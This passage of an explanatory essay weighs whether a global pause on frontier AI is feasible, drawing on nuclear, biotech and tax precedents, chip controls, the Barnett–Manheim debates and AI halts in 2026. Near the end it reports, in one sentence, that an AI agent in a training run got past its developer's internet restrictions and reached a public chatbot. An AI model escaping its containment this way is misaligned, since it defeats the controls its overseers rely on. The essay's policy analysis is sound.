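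The nuclear proposal closest to Elmore's idea is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States asked the UN to create an authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the plan failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later succeeded partly because it required much less of the leading powers.

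### Chips compared with nuclear material

Elmore's most practical argument from the nuclear case is about hardware. She told the Future of Life Institute it was fortunate that AI depends on advanced chips, which governments could limit and which she described as "kind of analogous to nuclear material."

Building a nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an industrial plant, so inspectors can track the material instead of monitoring every physicist. Frontier AI has a similar bottleneck. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that training it takes thousands of specialised and expensive chips. Their draft treaty would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

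Chips also come from very few suppliers. Elmore said on the radio that at almost every step of production only one company can do the work, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90 percent of the chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories make the essential component, so inspectors could record every chip that leaves them. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine. This advantage may not last, because China is working hard to make its own advanced chips.

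Large data centres are hard to hide. Elmore notes that they and their heat are visible from space. Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses about as much as a town. He is less confident about detecting small sites, where he would rely on compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and inspections requested by other countries. The IAEA has also had trouble detecting hidden nuclear plants. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.

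The comparison weakens once inspectors have found the chips. Uranium that is suitable for a bomb differs physically from reactor fuel, and a sample shows which it is. The same chip can train a dangerous model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, so inspectors would have to know what it was computing. Scher describes several possible methods:

- Chips could report their own activity, but a government that owned them might tamper with the reports.
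- Slow connections between groups of chips would hamper training, which needs constant exchanges of data, while leaving most ordinary use alone.
- Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results.

He says all of this research is at an early stage. Nuclear inspectors had decades to develop their methods, but a pause treaty would need most of its methods from the start.

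Another difference is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall with each new paper, while better algorithms let AI developers get more from the same chips, as Elmore acknowledges. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research on algorithms and prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. In 2024, PauseAI proposed a limit ten times higher, but also considered restricting the publication of training methods. Scher admits that verifying a research ban looks hard and calls it one of the plan's weak points. The IAEA has no equivalent task, since the NPT doesn't restrict theoretical research in physics.

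The nuclear analogy fails when it comes to copying. Every additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can duplicate it almost for free. Running it still takes chips, though far fewer than training it did. Hardware controls can thus prevent a dangerous model from being made but can do little to recall one. This supports Elmore's view that a pause needs a "cushion" and should begin well before anyone thinks the danger is close.

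### Objections to the nuclear precedent

The NPT came after the United States had used two bombs and five countries had tested their own, so critics can say that control came too late. But most of its members agreed not to build a weapon they had never had, which is a fair answer to the claim that nobody gives up a technology before it does harm. The treaty is a weaker precedent for a pause on frontier AI, because the leading countries would have to stop. The test ban and New START are better precedents for that, though they were narrower because they required the leaders only to limit what they had, without giving up the technology.

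The NPT also treats states unequally. It lets five keep their nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else, and it cannot be amended without the consent of all five. A similar AI treaty would let the United States and China continue with frontier AI and stop the rest, which is the opposite of what Elmore wants. Her defenders can reply that a pause would be fairer, since no country could train the forbidden models. But the NPT's unfairness is a large part of why the nuclear powers accepted it. Scher and colleagues try to address this by applying the halt to everyone while making the United States and China the first members of the council in charge.

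The most serious objection is that enforcement has sometimes meant war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and Iran has been attacked since. The NPT authorises none of this, and most countries that gave up the bomb did so without being attacked. Yet the plan in Scher's talk also allows for sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure if a country breaks the rules. Even where such methods destroy equipment, they can weaken inspections, as in Iran, where inspectors lost track of what remained. In an IAEA statement (2026) from June, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of the war's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime".

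Scher is cautious about how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. He notes that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons are also fairly easy to tell apart, but making an AI more capable makes it both more useful and more dangerous. That makes the NPT's bargain hard to copy, because the civilian benefit offered would be close to what the treaty forbids. He also points out that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous.

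One of his differences favours a pause. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its rivals, while a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers along with everyone else. Every government that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason to stop. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

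## Comparing the cases: do the analogies carry over to AI?

The precedents for an AI pause differ most in how much someone could gain by cheating and how easily others could catch them. Here are the five main cases compared with frontier AI as of December 2026.

| Case | Gain from defecting | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (Asilomar) | High for a scientist's career | Many biology laboratories | Poor, with no inspectors | Seven months | Work resumed under safety rules |
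| Human cloning | Low | A few expert teams | Poor | Over 20 years so far | No verified birth |
| Germline editing | Low so far, but rising | Gene editors with access to an IVF clinic | Poor before a birth | Since 2015 | One known violation, three children |
| NPT | High for a threatened state | Dozens of states | Fair for declared material, poor for secret plants | Since 1970 | Nine nuclear-armed states |
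| 1963 test ban | Modest, as underground tests stayed legal | A few states | Good, from a distance | Since 1963 | Members complied but tested underground |
| Frontier AI | Very high | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Good for large data centres, poor for small sites and algorithms | No global halt | Brief halts in 2026 |

Restraint lasted where cheating had little benefit or other people had a fair chance of noticing it. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby, and inspectors could look for uranium and plutonium. The biologists wanted to resume their work and faced no inspections. Their moratorium lasted only seven months, though they ended it openly and by agreement.

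Frontier AI is currently closest to the nuclear cases. The rewards are enormous, but few companies can do the largest training runs, and those runs need buildings that are visible in satellite images. The similarity may not last, because cheaper chips and better algorithms let more people train a given model in smaller buildings. A ban would therefore probably get harder to police each year.

### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

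Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, relied heavily on that trend, but he began by accepting that societies do restrain technologies. Some of the moratoriums he listed ended quickly, such as the recombinant DNA pause, a 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and a partial one on genetic screening in 2013. Others became law indefinitely, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and germline editing.

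He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of laws with no fixed expiry date that would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

Governments might ban AI development outright, as many did with cloning. They might also extend a pause meant to be short. Germany's nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months, but the country eventually closed all its plants. Or they might regulate so strictly that building anything became impractical, which is roughly Barnett's explanation for why American nuclear capacity has been flat since 1990. He thought an AI pause would tend to drag on because nobody knew how to prove that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, and because governments would fear a sudden jump in capabilities when companies restarted.

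This estimate of feasibility is higher than any Elmore has drawn from her own precedents. Barnett worried about how to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, which he thought might require a global police state.

Barnett compared the problem of keeping countries in an AI pause to tax havens. Governments have a common interest in taxing capital, but any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the others, and attempts to stop this have failed. He argued that a country that broke an AI pause would gain far more than a tax haven does, and might within a decade be richer than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that some country would probably defect unless there were something like a world government. Creating such a government might mean war with countries that refused to join.

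The comparison with tax havens holds better for countries' motives than for their means. A small island can become a tax haven by passing a law, but to become an AI haven it would need thousands of advanced chips, and the few companies that make them could refuse to sell. Governments have also cooperated on tax a little more than Barnett's argument implies. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. But the United States later secured an exemption for its companies, and it could demand one from an AI treaty too.

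### The falling cost of training

Chip controls work best while training is expensive, and Barnett expected the cost to fall quickly. By his figures, the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 percent, to 11 times their old level, reversing the increase would take about 3.5 halvings (log₂ 11), or 7 to 10 years at that rate.

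Better algorithms would shorten this time. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If that continued alongside the hardware trend, costs would halve 1.7 to 1.8 times a year, and the ban would lose its effect in about two years.

Those figures date from 2023. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, which is close to the older number. Barnett also used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. He put the cost of that computation at about $1 million. The cost was similar in 2025, when an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would have needed about 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million at a rental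 price of $2 an hour.

A treaty can avoid part of this problem by limiting the quantity of computing power instead of relying on its price. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the equivalent of 16 H100 chips without monitoring. A run of 10²⁴ operations on those chips would take about five years. Falling prices would make smuggling easier but wouldn't enlarge the allowance. Better algorithms, however, would let the same chips achieve more. Barnett's argument is therefore most troubling when applied to algorithms, and he thought that halting algorithmic progress would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

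Elmore doubts that progress would continue at the same rate during a pause. She told the Future of Life Institute that data centres are the main use for AI chips, so manufacturers would make fewer, and that engineers would take other jobs and might not come back. One reader of Barnett's essay replied that chips improve so fast because they are so profitable, and that a tenfold price rise would discourage people from developing the technology. Both are probably right about hardware. Elmore was less sure about algorithms. When her interviewer, Gus Dokker, suggested that algorithms would keep improving because they are useful elsewhere, she said she wasn't an expert.

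### Would a long pause need a police state?

Barnett said he would prefer even a global police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023, though, he thought the arguments for expecting one were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. He also argued that a pause might deprive people alive today of great wealth and of cures for ageing and disease. He preferred measures such as compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

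Dokker put a related objection to Elmore, asking whether a century-long pause would leave humanity without AI's help against pandemics or climate change. Elmore answered that rushing to build AI in time to help was a much greater risk than those problems. She also thought that if anyone made a pandemic capable of killing everyone, it would most likely be because of AI.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule to preserve it. Campaigning for a pause therefore adds little to the danger of tyranny, and most of its benefit comes from outcomes short of an indefinite halt. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that he distrusted arguments for promoting a policy its own supporters considered bad. Stein-Perlman's reply is a reasonable defence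 of campaigning, but if Barnett is right about what an indefinite pause requires, it also implies that the indefinite pause Elmore wants would collapse.

David Manheim objected that almost nobody in their debate had made the proposal Barnett was attacking. Manheim wanted a moratorium that would lead to permanent restrictions on unsafe systems while research continued, much as a ban on nuclear tests can allow laboratory work. He called this a stop button and argued that governments had to build it before they needed it.

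Barnett replied that Elmore, for one, seemed to be asking for a full pause like the one in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Manheim did not claim to speak for her, but understood her to want developers to prove that their powerful systems were safe. Her own definition of a pause fits both descriptions. Barnett was addressing Elmore's position in this exchange, whereas Nora Belrose, who feared that enforcing a ban would increase the risk of permanent tyranny, was criticising pauses in general. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a grim future if AI never came, but thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well.

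Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejected the fear that a stop would last for an extremely long time, arguing that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compared the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Her argument seems right over centuries, but the German reactors suggest that a society can go for decades without restarting something useful.

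### Technologies restrained without a world government

Jeffrey Heninger, whose research on overhangs Elmore has cited, answered Barnett by pointing to technologies that ordinary institutions had held back for about fifty years. American regulators made nuclear power so expensive that construction of new plants almost stopped after the late 1970s. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented much research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, although no general law forbids it. Trials that infect volunteers on purpose could speed up vaccine development, but regulation has kept them very rare.

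Heninger's evidence is also relevant to the comparison with tax havens, because expertise moves less easily than money. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. He thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, which favours pausing early.

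These examples weaken Barnett's claim about a police state, but in most of them the temptation to defy restraint was smaller than it is with AI. Utilities that couldn't build reactors could burn coal or gas, and nobody expected infecting volunteers to bring global dominance. The temptation with biological weapons was closer to that with AI, and the Soviet Union signed a ban on them and cheated. Heninger acknowledged that AI might bring great economic advantages, but argued in 2023 that politicians couldn't easily distinguish such promises from ordinary hype. Politicians now have more evidence to consider. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports on the company's evidence that its models are speeding up its research.

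Heninger's cases are most useful for judging a pause of about a century, the longest Elmore has suggested. He didn't claim that they settled what would happen over a thousand years.

### The China objection

Rivalry between states played little part in most of Heninger's cases, but it is the main concern of Karp and Amodei. In the passage Dawson read on WXXI, Karp complained that "Luddites" who wanted a pause would in effect let America's enemies win. Elmore had defended the original Luddites in 2024 as skilled workers who broke machines to protect their livelihoods, not out of fear of technology.

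Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that the United States should pause whatever China does. If your neighbour is building a bomb that might blow up in his face, she argued, building one yourself doesn't help. She said America was ahead, so it should be willing to stop first, and that even if China later caused a disaster, everyone would have lived longer in the meantime. This argument is persuasive if uncontrolled AI is the main danger. People who expect AI to remain controllable and to give its owners military power will see a unilateral pause as surrender.

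Elmore also questioned whether China wanted to race at all. She said its government could decide such matters centrally and had the immediate problem of stopping models from contradicting the Communist Party. She recalled that China had asked about a pause at the United Nations, and that others had accused it of trying to hold back its rivals because it was behind. She was tentative about all this and relied partly on what she had heard.

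In the same interview she said that China could probably build powerful language models if its government wanted them. By 2026, in her water-skier comparison, she instead stressed China's dependence on American companies. She said the Chinese company DeepSeek relies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and that American work also leaks or is stolen by corporate spies. She therefore argued that Amodei would achieve much more by closing Anthropic than by asking politicians to regulate it.

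Her two statements are in tension. Distillation can let a follower keep up cheaply, but the follower may also be able to advance without it. A company with no newer American models to copy could still try to train its own at greater cost, and Elmore's earlier remark implies that it might succeed.

If Chinese companies depend on American models, an American pause would slow them, especially if Washington also cut off advanced chips. It might not stop them, though, and they could eventually catch up with the paused American models. The argument for America stopping first is that it could allow time to negotiate. Elmore said on the radio that a treaty without China would not be global.

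### Halts in AI during 2026

Some frontier AI work did stop in 2026. In August, OpenAI suspended its biggest training run, and for two weeks it also stopped one stage of training on models it was preparing to release. It used the time to strengthen its defences, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

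OpenAI paused again in September after an AI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause has since ended.

These pauses resemble the recombinant DNA moratorium in that the developers stopped because they were worried, added precautions and decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI's August pause was shorter, at two weeks compared with the biologists' seven months. A company in a fierce race can evidently stop for a while. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, and in August a leading rival carried on. The September incident also provides a little of the evidence from real systems that Barnett found lacking in 2023.

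OpenAI's public statements go further than these pauses. Kahn reported in early September, before the second pause, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". If it seriously lobbies for them, Elmore will have an unexpected ally, but its promise does not yet bind any developer.

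The American government imposed a different kind of halt on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The company then disabled them for everyone. Two weeks later the government allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). It soon lifted the controls altogether, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

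Here officials used the kind of government power that Elmore thinks people in AI safety overlook to force a leading company, Amodei's own, to withdraw its best models almost at once. But the order restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones. It was also meant to keep a powerful technology from foreigners, whereas a pause treaty would require the United States to agree with other countries to stop developing it.
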